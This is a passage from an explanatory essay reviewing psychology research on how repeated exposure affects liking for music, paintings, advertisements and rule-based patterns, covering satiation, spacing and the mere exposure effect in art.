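Both results can be correct because the reviewers asked different questions. Montoya and colleagues estimated the shape of the curve across studies. Chmiel and Schubert asked whether each study's results were consistent with what they call a segmented inverted-U, where a study can match just one part of the curve. For example, a study that played each song five times and found that liking rose throughout would match the left-hand side. Their review covered complexity as well as familiarity, so a study could be compatible because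 people preferred moderately complex music, even if the study had little to do with repetition.

Most studies of music used too few presentations to find the whole curve. Szpunar and colleagues counted about 20 studies of exposure and liking for music published over the preceding century, and only two had used more than 20 presentations. One of those two found a small decline after 16 presentations. If most of the other studies stopped before liking peaked, their averaged results would show liking rising with exposure, even though each study would be compatible with an inverted U.

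But a study can easily be "compatible" with the inverted-U by chance. Suppose a study measures liking at three levels of exposure and the results are pure noise. The three averages can fall in six orders, and four of them fit the model: a steady rise, a steady fall, and the two orders with the middle level highest. So about two thirds of such studies would pass by chance. With two levels they would all pass, and with four levels a third would. The review's 50 out of 57 is more than noise would produce in studies with three or more levels, but many of the 50 could be studies in which liking simply rose, and those fit Zajonc's logarithmic formula just as well. Chmiel and Schubert's main target was the claim that music studies have refuted the inverted-U, and their review is better evidence against that claim than for the inverted-U itself. They accept that Berlyne's arousal explanation may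 be wrong even if the curve is right.

Montoya and colleagues found a negative quadratic effect, meaning that the curve of liking against repetition bends downwards. A curve that rises and then levels off also bends downwards, so this effect alone doesn't show that liking ever fell. The most convincing evidence of a fall comes from experiments that measured liking on both sides of a peak.

### Listening closely and listening in the background

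Szpunar and colleagues found such a peak in the second of their three experiments, which replaced bare piano tones with 15-second excerpts from recordings of music by composers such as Bach, Mozart and Tchaikovsky. Each of 40 undergraduates heard two excerpts twice, two 8 times and two 32 times, in random order. Half listened closely because they had to name the lead instrument each time. The other half heard the music quietly in one ear while they followed the Stephen King story in the other. Everyone then rated these six excerpts and six new ones.

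Schellenberg and colleagues repeated the experiment with 108 students in Toronto and Montréal, using short piano versions of classical pieces. This time the attentive listeners had to say whether each piece sounded happy or sad. The table compares ratings of the repeated excerpts with ratings of new ones.

| Experiment and type of listening | After 2 hearings | After 8 hearings | After 32 hearings |
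| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Szpunar and colleagues, close | Higher | Highest | No different |
| Schellenberg and colleagues, close | Highest | No different | Lower |
| Szpunar and colleagues, background | Higher | Higher still | Highest |
| Schellenberg and colleagues, background | No reliable difference | No reliable difference | Higher |

These changes in liking are large for this field. Among the attentive listeners in the first experiment, average liking ranged from 3.50 to 4.65 on a seven-point scale. The drop between 8 and 32 hearings was statistically reliable and erased the entire increase from earlier repetition.

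Attentive listeners may move along the same curve as background listeners, only faster. If a background listener takes in a quarter as much of the music, and both processes in the invented formula therefore run at a quarter of the speed, her liking peaks after 29 hearings instead of 7. It has risen by about 0.4 points after 2 hearings, 1.2 after 8 and 1.9 after 32. An experimenter who stopped at 32 would see only a steady rise, as both research teams did with background listeners. If this explanation is right, those listeners would eventually have tired of the music, but neither experiment went on long enough to test this.

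The groups also differed in other ways. Schellenberg and colleagues set the music at 2% of its maximum amplitude for the background listeners, who first heard the excerpts at normal volume when they rated them. The excerpts may therefore have seemed partly familiar but still fresh. The background listeners had also just spent about 25 minutes pressing buttons in response to the story, and might have welcomed any music afterward. This cannot explain why they preferred the excerpts they had heard 32 times to new ones, but it may have affected how bored they felt.

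The peak came earlier in the second experiment, at 2 hearings instead of 8. Schellenberg and colleagues suggest this is because their piano versions were simpler than the original recordings, or because telling happy music from sad is easier than identifying an oboe. Both explanations fit Berlyne's theory, but the theory can easily explain a peak after someone has found it. The experiments tested only 2, 8 and 32 hearings, so the true peaks could have been closer together, at 4 and 6 for example.

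These results fit poorly with some explanations of why repetition increases liking. Each listener heard two of the excerpts 32 times each, which accounted for 64 of the 84 presentations. If people liked things mainly because they appeared more often than the things around them, attentive listeners should have liked these two excerpts best.

The misattribution theory, in which listeners mistake ease of processing for liking until they recognize the music, explains the results better. Attentive listeners recognized the most repeated excerpts almost perfectly, with an average confidence of 6.94 out of 7 in the second experiment. But in both experiments liking and recognition at first rose together. When Schellenberg and colleagues combined their two groups, liking rose until recognition reached about 5.5 out of 7, then fell. And if listeners had merely stopped mistaking ease for liking, their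 ratings should have returned to the level for new music. In the second experiment they fell below it, which suggests that something else was actively reducing liking.

Szpunar and colleagues propose that people like a piece more while they are learning how it works, and get bored when they have nothing left to learn. Berlyne instead attributes the early increase in liking to learning that the piece is safe. A listener could find a piece perfectly safe after one hearing and still enjoy discovering an inner melody on the sixth.

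### Daily listening, spacing and breaks

Madison and Schiölde thought that earlier experiments had found satiation partly because their conditions, such as hearing the same 15 seconds of Haydn 32 times in an afternoon, were so unlike ordinary listening. They gave their 15 participants CDs of the 40 excerpts, each 38 to 75 seconds long, and asked them to play a whole CD every day for about four weeks. Participants listened at home or in the car, mostly while doing chores, eating or working. They rated the excerpts at the 1st, 10th, 19th and 28th hearings.

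Average liking rose throughout. Participants also rated how dull each excerpt was, a nearly direct measure of tedium, and these ratings did not change reliably over the four weeks. Four of the 15 participants liked the music slightly less at the 19th or 28th hearing, almost always for the simpler music. The largest drop was about one point on a ten-point scale and was not statistically significant.

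These results may not hold for other listeners or other music. Schiölde recruited participants through music professionals she knew, their average age was 51, and they had agreed to listen to unfamiliar music for 40 minutes a day. People willing to do that may be unusually slow to tire of music. The excerpts came from the researchers' own record collections, so they may also have been better than average. Fifteen people are enough to show that average liking rose in this group, but if the four possible exceptions really were getting bored, the sample is too small to tell whether such people make up a tenth of listeners or half of them.

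The study also had no unheard excerpts for comparison at the end, because every participant heard all 40 excerpts the same number of times. A larger sample wouldn't fix this. If ratings rose for some other reason, such as participants wanting to feel that nearly 19 hours of listening had been worthwhile, the results would look the same. The two-phase experiments don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that repetition caused the changes they measured, but Madison and Schiölde's study is closer to how people listen to music in everyday life.

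Spacing could account for much of the difference. Suppose that half of a listener's tedium fades between one day's hearing and the next. In the invented formula, her tedium would then never exceed 0.2 points, and her liking would climb towards 2.8 points without ever peaking. She could still enjoy a song after years of hearing it once a day, even if she would tire of it in an afternoon of repeated plays. But Madison and Schiölde did not have a group that heard the excerpts close together, and their participants also differed from the students in age, attention and interest in music, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference is due to spacing.

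Psychologists have good reason to expect tedium to fade. In habituation, the simplest form of learning, a response weakens when a stimulus is repeated and usually recovers after a break. If liking behaves the same way, a song that someone is sick of in June may be pleasant again in September. This would also help explain why Bornstein's meta-analysis found larger effects of exposure when people waited before giving ratings, since the wait would let tedium fade while leaving familiarity largely intact.

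However, both Szpunar and colleagues and Schellenberg and colleagues collected liking ratings only straight after the exposure phase. Their experiments show that closely spaced repetition makes people like music less soon afterwards, but not whether they are still tired of it a week later. That is easier to study with streaming services' records of repeat plays.

Even a few close repetitions may be enough to cause some tedium. In *The Effects of Repeated Exposure on Musical Reward*, a conference poster by Glassman and Russo (2025), people chose their most and least preferred genres and then rated pieces from both over five repetitions. Liking fell with repetition (coefficient −0.28), while pieces that people found more familiar received higher ratings (coefficient 0.37).

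These coefficients resemble the two terms in the invented formula, and the same caution applies. The −0.28 is the estimated effect of repetition with familiarity held constant. But repetition normally makes a piece more familiar, so this figure leaves out much of the liking that repetition adds. It is closer to an estimate of tedium alone than to the total change in liking, which would depend on how fast familiarity rose. The participants also rated the music at every repetition, which may be more tiring than just hearing it.

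### Simple, complex and extreme works

Berlyne's theory predicts that complex works can be repeated more often than simple ones before liking falls. Madison and Schiölde designed their study mainly to test this. They used professional musicians' ratings of complexity to choose ten excerpts at each of four levels, from very simple to quite complex. They expected liking for the simple music to fall over the month and liking for the complex music to rise, but liking rose by about the same amount at every level. The excerpts seem to have differed in complexity as intended, because participants who knew nothing about the ratings found the simplest music the dullest.

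The excerpts were all broadly pop, rock, jazz or world music, so the range may have been too narrow. The slight declines among the four possible exceptions fit Berlyne's pattern, since nearly all were for music at the two lowest levels. But there were only a handful of these declines, and none was statistically significant.

Across their three experiments, Szpunar and colleagues found the most satiation for the most complex material. Attentive listeners showed no satiation for bare piano tones even after 64 hearings. In the third experiment, 60 students heard similar tones played on six instruments. Those who listened closely liked the tones a little more after 4 hearings than with none, then somewhat less after 64. Both changes were less than half as large as those for the orchestral excerpts. At first sight, this is the opposite of what Berlyne predicted.

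The researchers suggest that liking can fall a lot only if it has first risen a lot. People never came to like the bare tones much, so they had little liking to lose. This can't fully explain satiation, though, because the students who heard the piano pieces lost more liking than they had gained. The theory is mostly about how soon liking peaks, and the evidence on that slightly supports it. Liking peaked at 4 hearings for the tones on various instruments and at 8 for the orchestral music. But the experimenters tested 4, 16 and 64 hearings of the tones and 2, 8 and 32 of the orchestral excerpts, so the difference could come from the numbers they chose.

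Some music may be so strange that repetition never increases liking for it. In *Emptying rooms*, Chmiel and Schubert (2018) played people a moderately unusual piece and an extreme one once a week for three weeks. Liking for the moderately unusual piece fitted the inverted-U. For the extreme piece, 32% of listeners gave ratings near the bottom of the scale every time.

Chmiel and Schubert conclude that the inverted-U might not hold for extreme music, but three hearings are very few. On Berlyne's theory, these listeners could be so far to the right on the Wundt curve that three hearings barely move them, and they might start to enjoy the piece at the thirtieth. The theory can explain almost any flat result this way unless someone specifies beforehand how many hearings should be enough. This may not matter much in practice, because few people will listen thirty times to a piece they hate unless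 they have another reason to.

Works that are hard to make sense of may also hold people's attention for longer. Liu and colleagues recorded brain activity while participants looked at the same photographs of buildings twice. Half were ordinary photographs and half were blurred composites of nine exposures. On the second viewing, an electrical response that psychologists associate with sustained attention was weaker for the ordinary photographs, from about one second after the picture appeared. For the composites, the change was not statistically significant. Judgments of beauty did not change for either kind, so people may start to pay less attention to a picture before they like it less. But the second viewing always came in the second half of the session, when everyone was more tired, and the study was too short to show whether lower attention leads to lower liking.

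### Fewer but stronger chills

People can also tire of a kind of experience, even when every work that provides it is new to them. *Repeated exposure decreases aesthetic chills likelihood but increases intensity* (Schoeller, Christov-Moore and colleagues, 2025) examined the shivers and goosebumps that some people get from music or films. "Repeated exposure" here means that each of the 58 participants watched six different videos in random order, not the same video several times. The videos included Charlie Chaplin's speech from *The Great Dictator* and a crowd of 1,500 singing Leonard Cohen's "Hallelujah". The researchers had chosen them because about half or more of earlier viewers had reported chills.

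The odds that a viewer would get chills fell by about 23% with each further video, after adjusting for mood and for differences between people and videos. Over the whole session, the odds fell by nearly three quarters from the first video to the sixth. But among viewers who did get chills, the intensity of the chills rose by about 0.37 points per video on a scale from 0 to 10, and the chills lasted longer.

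Average intensity may have risen partly because people who get only faint chills stopped having them after two or three videos. That would raise the average among the remaining people even if nobody's chills became stronger. The analysis of intensity did not separate this effect from a real strengthening of chills, and the order of the videos explained only 4.5% of the variation. The fall in likelihood is harder to dismiss, but it could be due to fatigue from watching half an hour of emotional videos and filling in a questionnaire after each one.

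Schoeller and colleagues asked participants how much they liked each video but did not analyze the answers. Viewers could get fewer chills and still like the videos just as much, so the study is weak evidence about satiation in liking. It does suggest that switching to a different title is not always enough to keep an experience fresh. Familiarity with a shared style, which the experiments on learning a formula examine, might have the opposite effect.

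### Remembering a work after tiring of it

Advertisers call satiation wear-out. They want people to both remember and like a brand, and these goals can require different amounts of repetition. In *Advertising Repetition*, a meta-analysis of experiments, Schmidt and Eisend (2015) found that attitudes were most favorable at about ten exposures. Recall rose linearly and did not level off before the eighth exposure.

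Ten exposures is close to the peak of about nine that Bornstein found typical of laboratory studies of mere exposure. That peak is an average across experiments in which people had little choice but to watch, so an advertiser can't use it to predict when a particular campaign will start to annoy people. Viewers at home can look away, which may slow satiation in the same way as background listening. They may also see the advertisement over several months instead of in one sitting.

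The music experiments showed a clearer difference between memory and liking. Students who listened attentively to the piano pieces were most confident of recognizing the excerpts they had heard 32 times, but liked those excerpts least. How well they remembered the music was therefore a poor guide to how much they liked it.

The same caution applies to recent research on pop hooks, the short phrases that catch listeners' attention and stick in their memory. *New psychology research sheds light on why certain pop song hooks stick* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Bethany Nixon, Timothy Byron and their colleagues in Australia. In the first, 66 students each heard two unfamiliar pop songs, one once and the other five times. They solved easy sudoku puzzles during one song and just listened to the other. Then they heard each song once more and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show when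 parts of it stood out and felt easy to remember.

The slider ratings averaged 6.76 points higher at the sixth hearing than at the second. Choruses got higher ratings than verses, even when listeners were distracted. Speech and other verbal distractions made the hooks seem less catchy, which fits the idea that people keep a hook in mind by silently singing it to themselves.

The students rated how memorable the songs were, and separately rated their enjoyment on a ten-point scale. A song can be memorable because it is annoying. Six hearings is also below the point where liking usually peaks, so even if enjoyment had risen along with memorability, it might have stopped rising by the twentieth hearing, when the hook would presumably be even more memorable.

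## Do people come to like real artworks, good and bad, by seeing them more often?

Psychologists study the effects of exposure using nonsense words and black octagons because people have few other reasons to like or dislike them. Paintings have a subject, a style and sometimes a reputation, and some are better than others. If repetition makes people like paintings regardless of quality, then part of the admiration for famous works may come from how often people have seen them. But seeing a painting again might also help people notice what is good or bad about it, in which case they would come to like good paintings more and bad ones less.

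### How often books print a painting

The best-known evidence that exposure affects liking for real art concerns the Impressionists. In *Gustave Caillebotte, French Impressionism, and mere exposure* (2003), Cornell psychologist James Cutting began with the collection of Gustave Caillebotte, a wealthy painter who bought his friends' work when they had little other income. Caillebotte left the collection to the French state when he died in 1894, and after years of argument the state took about half. Cutting paired each of 66 pictures that Caillebotte had owned or painted with another by the same artist, similar in date, style and subject.

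To estimate how often people had seen each picture, Cutting and an assistant spent 20 months searching Cornell's libraries. They looked through about 6,000 books and found 4,232 reproductions in 980 of them. Five of the pictures appeared only twice, while Renoir's *Bal du Moulin de la Galette* appeared 282 times. A picture that appears often in books is probably also common on posters and calendars, though these counts don't measure what any particular student had seen.

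Cutting then showed the pairs to 166 undergraduates and asked which picture in each pair they liked better. They chose the more widely printed one 59% of the time, and they chose it more often when the gap in printing was larger (*r* = 0.54, using the logarithms of the counts). The students said they recognized fewer than 3% of the pictures, and differences in recognition did not predict which picture they preferred. Two other groups saw a smaller set of pairs. In one, 19 faculty members and graduate students chose the more widely printed picture 57% of the time, and in the other, a class of 112 chose it 58% of the time. Judgments of how complex the pictures were, or how typical of Impressionism, did not explain the preference.

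Students who had visited the Musée d'Orsay in Paris, which owns many of these pictures, recognized about seven times as many as the other students did, yet both groups chose the more widely printed picture 59% of the time. This seems to count against the exposure account, because the visitors had presumably seen the famous pictures more often and might be expected to prefer them more. But if liking depends on the logarithm of exposure, as in Zajonc's formula, preference depends on the ratio of exposures between the two pictures, and someone who has seen both twice as often has the same ratio. Only 13 students had been to the museum, so this is a small test.

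The larger problem is that authors may print some paintings more often because those paintings are better. Several of Cutting's colleagues suggested that the students were simply picking the better picture. He replied, "I don't believe this for a moment", and offered two more studies.

In one experiment, Cutting showed 24 of the pairs to 63 children at a Montessori school, aged six to nine. They chose the more widely printed picture 51% of the time, no better than chance, while undergraduates had chosen it 59% of the time for the same pairs. The children's preferences correlated between age groups at more than 0.63, so they weren't answering at random, and they seemed to like bright colors. Cutting concluded that the adults' preference came from years of seeing art, which the children had not had.

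This shows that adults respond to something that children don't. The difference could come from exposure to those particular pictures, or adults may have learned to see qualities in a painting that a seven-year-old misses. Few people would conclude that two novels were equally good because children could not tell which was better.

### The classroom experiment

Cutting's other study is much better evidence, because he controlled how often students saw each picture. At the start of each of 21 lectures in a perception course, he showed about a dozen Impressionist pictures for two seconds each, without comment. The pictures came in 51 pairs, and over the semester students saw the less widely printed picture in each pair four times and the other once. At a later lecture, 116 students saw each pair side by side and chose the picture they liked better.

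Students who had seen pictures in lectures picked the more widely printed picture only 48% of the time. The class in the first study, which had seen none in lectures, had picked it 57% of the time for the same pairs. Of the 50 pairs where the proportion changed, it fell in 41. Cutting had not assigned students to the two groups at random, and the first class had taken the course two years earlier. But tastes probably hadn't changed much over those two years, because the class of 112, which took the course in between, had preferences for 25 of the pairs that closely matched those of the first class.

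The paintings did not get better or worse during the semester, so quality alone can't explain the change. Cutting argues that exposure explains both the students' original preference and its disappearance, but the experiment doesn't establish that much. Suppose a student's preference depends on the difference in quality between two paintings plus the difference in how often she has seen them. Showing her the less famous one more often will move her choices towards it, whatever the difference in quality. The experiment therefore shows that exposure matters, but not how much of the original 57% was due to it.

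### Exposure and the canon

Cutting argues more broadly that exposure helps maintain the artistic canon, the works a culture holds in high esteem. Museums and publishers keep reproducing certain paintings, the public comes to like them, and the public's interest gives museums and publishers a reason to reproduce them again. Curators and authors also grow up seeing these paintings.

Cutting's data on museums fit this account. Students somewhat preferred paintings in the Musée d'Orsay to paintings elsewhere, but this preference disappeared once he accounted for how often the paintings had appeared in books. He also found no sign that Caillebotte had exceptional taste. Students chose pictures from Caillebotte's collection 47.5% of the time, slightly less often than the pictures Cutting had matched to them.

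This claim is about how paintings stay famous. Cutting attributes their initial fame largely to historical accident. He assumes that canonical paintings deserve their place, and that many neglected works deserve one just as much. A more skeptical reader could conclude that people would come to admire almost anything they saw often enough. Four philosophers set out to test that conclusion.

### Kinkade and Millais

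In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, Meskin, Phelan and colleagues (2013) pointed out that Cutting's results might show only that people prefer the more familiar of two equally good paintings. To test bad paintings, they used the work of Thomas Kinkade, an American painter whom critics have treated with contempt. For comparison, they used lesser-known paintings by the Victorian artist John Everett Millais, roughly matched to Kinkade's in subject and palette.

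The press release *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013) reports that 57 students saw some paintings more often than others during classes over seven weeks, then rated all 60 images on a ten-point scale. The more often they had seen a Kinkade painting, the less they liked it.

Accounts conflict on whether students came to like Millais's paintings more. A second press release, the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it*, quotes one of the researchers as saying that they did. The Tennessee release reports no significant change. The researchers' own article, *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues), mentions only that Millais did not suffer the same decline as Kinkade. *Bad Art Definitely Bad, Science Confirms*, in the art magazine Hyperallergic, describes a graph from the paper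 in which ratings of Millais go up. These accounts can all be true if the average rating rose by an amount small enough to be chance. In that case, the study found that repetition made people like Kinkade less, but found no reliable evidence that it made them like Millais more. The paper's introduction likewise claims an effect only for the bad paintings.

The researchers suggest that repeated viewing let students notice what was wrong with the Kinkades, including the garish colors and hackneyed imagery. Aaron Meskin compares the paintings to a badly made ale, whose faults may not be obvious at the first sip but become so after a few drinks.

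Boredom probably doesn't explain the lower ratings, although Berlyne's theory predicts that people tire soonest of simple, predictable works. The Leeds release mentions only four or five showings of the most repeated paintings over seven weeks, which left plenty of time for tedium to fade. General weariness with Kinkade doesn't explain the result either, because it should have affected his rarely shown paintings too.

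Another possibility is that repetition strengthens people's first reactions. Cutting cites a 1972 experiment by Brickman and colleagues in which the effect of exposure depended on whether the initial response was favorable. If students disliked the Kinkade paintings from the start, seeing them more often could lower their ratings even if the students discovered no faults in them. Meskin and colleagues argue, however, that the paintings were not "negative" stimuli in psychologists' usual sense.

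### Who decides which art is bad?

The website Gizmodo objected that the researchers had chosen the "good" and "bad" art themselves. They did rely largely on their own judgment, along with that of critics, but this seems to me a minor problem for the original experiment, since few critics would rank Kinkade above Millais.

A more important limitation is that the students rated 60 images by only two painters, one good and one bad. Kinkade and Millais differ in period, nationality, technique and fame as well as in quality, and any of these differences could affect how liking for their paintings changes with repeated viewing. Hyperallergic notes, for example, that more of the participants had heard of Millais. Measuring one Norwegian and one Spaniard many times would not show which country has taller people, and adding more paintings by the same two artists would not solve this problem either.

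The researchers' plans for a follow-up raise a further difficulty. They considered using the painter Armen Eloyan as another example of bad art, because a critic had written that his work looked as if he had squeezed unmixed paint straight onto the canvas. But they gradually came to enjoy the paintings, finding some smart or funny. They dropped him from the experiment, reasoning that they should have come to like the paintings less if they were bad.

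It is reasonable for researchers to change their minds about a painter, but if they exclude every "bad" artist whose work people like more after repeated viewing, they will be left with those whose work people like less, and the experiment will almost certainly support the hypothesis. To avoid this, they would need to fix the list of bad artists before anyone had viewed the paintings repeatedly, preferably by asking people who didn't know the hypothesis.

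Meskin and colleagues also propose repeated viewing as a rough test of quality, in which people should come to like bad art less and other art more. Kinkade's paintings fail the test, since people liked them less after seeing them more often. Millais, whom the researchers chose as the good painter, doesn't clearly pass, because liking for his paintings did not reliably rise.

### Abstract paintings in a single session

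More recent experiments found no gain in liking for paintings. Anna Smith's doctoral dissertation at Duke University, *The Roles of Implicit and Explicit Memory on Aesthetic Experiences* (2025), used the standard two-phase design with several kinds of image. Each participant saw a randomly chosen half of the images beforehand and gave ratings on scales from 1 to 5.

| Images | Times shown beforehand | What people rated | New images | Repeated images |
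| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 abstract paintings | 3 | Liking | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| 20 abstract paintings | 3 | Liking | 2.98 | 2.97 |
| 20 abstract paintings | 3 | How moving they were | 3.19 | 2.96 |
| 24 Chinese characters | 5 | Beauty | 3.38 | 3.44 |
| 42 AI-generated paintings, first experiment | 3 | Liking | 3.13 | 3.17 |
| 42 AI-generated paintings, second experiment | 3 | Liking | 3.11 | 3.13 |

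In the first of these experiments, 87 people saw each repeated painting for three seconds at a time while judging whether its colors were warm or cool. Smith estimated the effect of repetition at 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.07, which rules out anything but a very small effect under these conditions.

Cutting's classroom result was much larger. If viewers' impressions are normally distributed, a fall from 57% to 48% implies that the extra showings made the lesser-known paintings about 0.3 standard deviations more appealing. Smith's null result is therefore hard to attribute to ratings being less sensitive than choices. Timing may be a better explanation, because Cutting spread the showings over a semester and waited at least 12 days before the test, while Smith's participants did everything in one sitting. Smith suggests that seeing a painting on separate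 occasions may let people connect it with more memories. Her paintings were also abstract, while Cutting's showed people and places.

In the next experiment, Smith asked one group how much they liked 20 of the abstract paintings and another how much the paintings moved them. She told the second group that a powerful painting could be strange or even ugly. Repetition made no difference to liking, but the second group found the repeated paintings less moving. The difference of 0.23 points is about as large as the positive effects in many studies of exposure.

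Smith thinks this may be because people have to interpret an abstract painting, and doing so repeatedly can be tiring. Her earlier experiments give some support to the idea that being moved depends on finding a personal meaning. On the five-point scale for being moved, people rated paintings about a point higher when the paintings spontaneously reminded them of something in their own lives. When Smith required people to come up with a memory for every painting, their ratings were lower than for paintings that had brought back a memory unprompted. Three quick showings may make a painting stop feeling new without helping people find a personal meaning in it.

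The experiment with Chinese characters was meant to test whether the procedure could produce the classic repetition effect with materials used in classic studies. The 36 students rated characters they had already seen as slightly more beautiful, but the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Smith's results therefore don't show whether people resist repetition effects for art in particular or whether short sessions like this one produce little effect with any material.

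### Does repetition make AI images seem more authentic?

People tend to believe a statement more after hearing it several times, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Smith wondered whether seeing AI-generated paintings repeatedly would similarly make them begin to look human-made. She used the image generator DALL·E 2 to produce 42 surrealist landscapes and showed people half of them three times. Afterwards, she told them that some of the images were by digital artists and others by AI, although all of them were by AI. Participants rated how much they liked each image and how likely it was that a human had made it.

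With 88 participants, repetition shifted judgments towards "human" by about 0.15 standard deviations. This was statistically significant on a conventional test, but Smith's own, more cautious analysis was inconclusive. When she repeated the experiment with 303 people, the shift was only 0.03 standard deviations, with average ratings of 2.90 for new images and 2.93 for repeated ones. Repetition didn't change how much people liked the images in either experiment.

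Other researchers have since found that repetition does affect a related judgment, how credible people find an image. Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026), in *Registered report*, showed people genuine and AI-generated images and asked how credible they were. Participants judged repeated images more credible than new ones, whether the images were genuine or AI-generated. In a registered report, a journal reviews a study's plan before the researchers know the results, which makes it harder for them to choose a favorable analysis afterwards.

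The two sets of results may be compatible, because Smith and Grinfeld asked different questions. One is whether an image is credible as a record of something that happened. The other is who painted a surrealist landscape, which is a question about style, since such a landscape doesn't record anything. Seeing the same landscape three times teaches a viewer nothing about the brushwork of humans and machines. Grinfeld and colleagues leave open what causes their effect.

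People can also believe an image is human-made without liking it. In Smith's larger experiment, people tended to like the images they thought were human-made (*r* = 0.38), but this doesn't show which judgment influenced the other. For example, someone who likes a picture may be reluctant to believe a machine made it.

### Does repetition sort good work from bad?

If repetition brings out the quality of a painting, some paintings should gain from it more consistently than others. For her second experiment on liking, Smith chose the 20 paintings that had gained most from repetition in the first experiment. They did not gain again with new viewers, so most of their earlier advantage was probably due to chance.

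Smith also asked a separate group to rate each of the original 64 paintings once. In the first experiment, repetition had slightly increased liking for the paintings this group rated in the middle of the range, rather than for the most popular ones. This was only a pattern on a graph, and popularity is not the same as quality, but it is not what one would expect if repetition favored the best work. The raters agreed only weakly (an average correlation of 0.31), so even if repetition helps each viewer sort the paintings, different viewers may sort them differently.

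Three seconds at a time may be too short for anyone to discover what is good about an abstract painting. Students in the Kinkade experiment saw the paintings over weeks, and it is the only one of these studies in which liking for real paintings fell with repetition. A convincing test would use a similarly long schedule and many painters, ranked beforehand by independent judges. Researchers could then check whether extra showings had a more positive effect for higher-ranked painters.

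Until someone runs that test, the evidence supports a smaller role for exposure than the extreme skeptic imagines. If the effect of 0.3 standard deviations from Cutting's classroom applied to any pair of paintings, extra showings would lead viewers to choose the more familiar of two equally appealing works about 58% of the time. If one painting were more appealing by a full standard deviation, viewers would choose it 76% of the time without any extra showings, and about 69% of the time if the other painting received them. One semester of slides could therefore reverse viewers' preference between two nearly equal paintings, but not between two that differ greatly in appeal. Decades of unequal exposure might have a larger effect.

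## Does exposure to some works make people like others built on the same formula?

In the experiments on paintings, people judged pictures they had already seen. The results are relevant to a museum, which can keep showing the same picture. But a songwriter or film studio needs people to like something new, so past exposure helps only if liking for old works carries over to new ones.

Around 1903, the psychologist Meyer claimed as a general law that listeners prefer melodies with a certain kind of ending. According to *Neural Correlates of Familiarity in Music Listening*, his student Paul Farnsworth replied that training could change which endings people prefer. If Farnsworth was right, a preference learned through training also applies to tunes not yet written. But ordinary melodies are poor tests of this because everyone has heard thousands of them, so later researchers invented rules that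 no participant could have met before.

### Letter strings with hidden rules

The standard demonstration, Gordon and Holyoak's *Implicit Learning and Generalization of the "Mere Exposure" Effect* (1983), used an artificial grammar, which is a small network of points joined by one-way arrows, with a letter on each arrow. Following the arrows from the entrance to an exit and writing down the letters produces a permitted string. This grammar permits XXRR and XMVTTRX but not XMRX.

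One group of 36 students just looked at 16 permitted strings, five times each. They then rated how much they liked 24 new strings on a scale from 1 to 7. Half of the new strings obeyed the rules and half broke them, often by a single misplaced letter. The experimenters didn't mention that there were any rules until after the ratings. Another 46 students memorized the 16 strings and were told that rules existed before they rated the new ones. A control group of 22 rated the new strings without having seen any others.

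| Group | Liking for new strings that obey the rules | Liking for new strings that break the rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No earlier exposure | 3.54 | 3.67 |
| Looked at permitted strings | 4.29 | 3.89 |
| Memorized permitted strings | 4.52 | 4.03 |

The control group slightly preferred the rule-breaking strings, though not reliably, so the permitted ones weren't more attractive to begin with. The students who had only looked at strings rated permitted ones 0.75 points higher than the control group did, and rule-breaking ones 0.22 points higher. The difference between those two increases, about half a point, is the structural exposure effect.

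The smaller gain for rule-breaking strings may have come from partial resemblance, since these strings contained the same letters and many of the same letter pairs. Exposure may also have put people in a better mood, as it may have in the experiment by Monahan and colleagues.

It is less clear what the students had learned. Earlier research on such grammars suggests that people learn which pairs of letters can occur and in what positions, rather than the whole network. A "formula" in this sense may be little more than a set of familiar fragments. An experiment with tunes suggests that liking can sometimes depend on more than fragments. Participants heard tunes in which one part mirrored another, rising where the other fell, and later preferred new tunes with the same property. When the experimenters asked them directly which tunes followed the rule, they couldn't tell.

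### Learning the rules without liking the results

In all three of their experiments, Newell and Bright (2001) found that the rules behind the strings of symbols people had studied influenced how much they liked new strings. The effect was small and easy to remove. It disappeared when the new strings used different symbols, when people memorized fragments and then rated whole strings, and when the rating task made them process the strings differently. In all three cases, people could still judge which strings obeyed the rules.

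Newell and Bright concluded that people judge whether a string follows the rules by trying to recall what they studied, but like a string because it is easy to process, which requires seeing it in much the same form as before. If the same is true of music, listeners who learned a chord pattern from piano ballads might recognize it on distorted guitars without liking it more as a result.

Familiarity with the symbols also matters. In another set of experiments, people learned the rules of a grammar whether its characters were very familiar, moderately familiar or strange to them. With very familiar characters, they came to prefer new strings that obeyed the rules. With moderately familiar ones, they came to prefer only the strings they had already seen, and with strange ones, exposure had no effect on liking. Someone new to a style may therefore have to get used to its sounds before she can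 enjoy its patterns.

### Prototypes

A formula can also be what psychologists call a prototype, a central example that other works resemble more or less closely. Gordon and Holyoak's second experiment tested whether people come to like a prototype they have never seen.

The researchers made each prototype by randomly coloring half the squares of a 10-by-10 grid blue and the rest orange, then made variations by switching the colors of a few squares. Twenty people saw only variations, each of which differed from its prototype by at least three squares. Another twenty saw the prototypes themselves. Everyone saw 40 presentations based on one prototype and 20 based on another, for three seconds each, and then rated ten patterns that ranged from the exact prototypes to grids with half the squares switched.

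People liked patterns less the further they were from the prototype. Those who had never seen the prototypes liked them about as much as those who had seen them dozens of times. People may have found a prototype familiar because it was closer to a typical variation than the variations were to one another. An average variation differed from its prototype by about 8 squares and from another such variation by about 14.

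This result is encouraging for producers because it suggests that a typical work could benefit from exposure to its whole genre. But the effect was fragile. In a preliminary study with only one prototype, Gordon and Holyoak found no effect of exposure. In pilot tests, the preference for patterns near the prototype disappeared when people rated more than ten patterns. Gordon and Holyoak suspected that repeated ratings reduce differences in liking, as had happened in other exposure studies.

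### A musical scale nobody grew up with

Psyche Loui and her colleagues ran similar experiments with music, using the Bohlen-Pierce scale. Most of the world's scales repeat at the octave, where the frequency of a note doubles. The Bohlen-Pierce scale repeats where the frequency triples, and divides that interval into 13 equal steps. The frequency of the note n steps above a starting frequency f is

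f(n) = f × 3^(n/13)

Each step raises the frequency by about 8.8%, compared with 5.9% for the smallest step on a piano. Steps 0, 6 and 10 have frequencies close to the ratio 3:5:7, so they sound reasonably good together and can serve as a chord.

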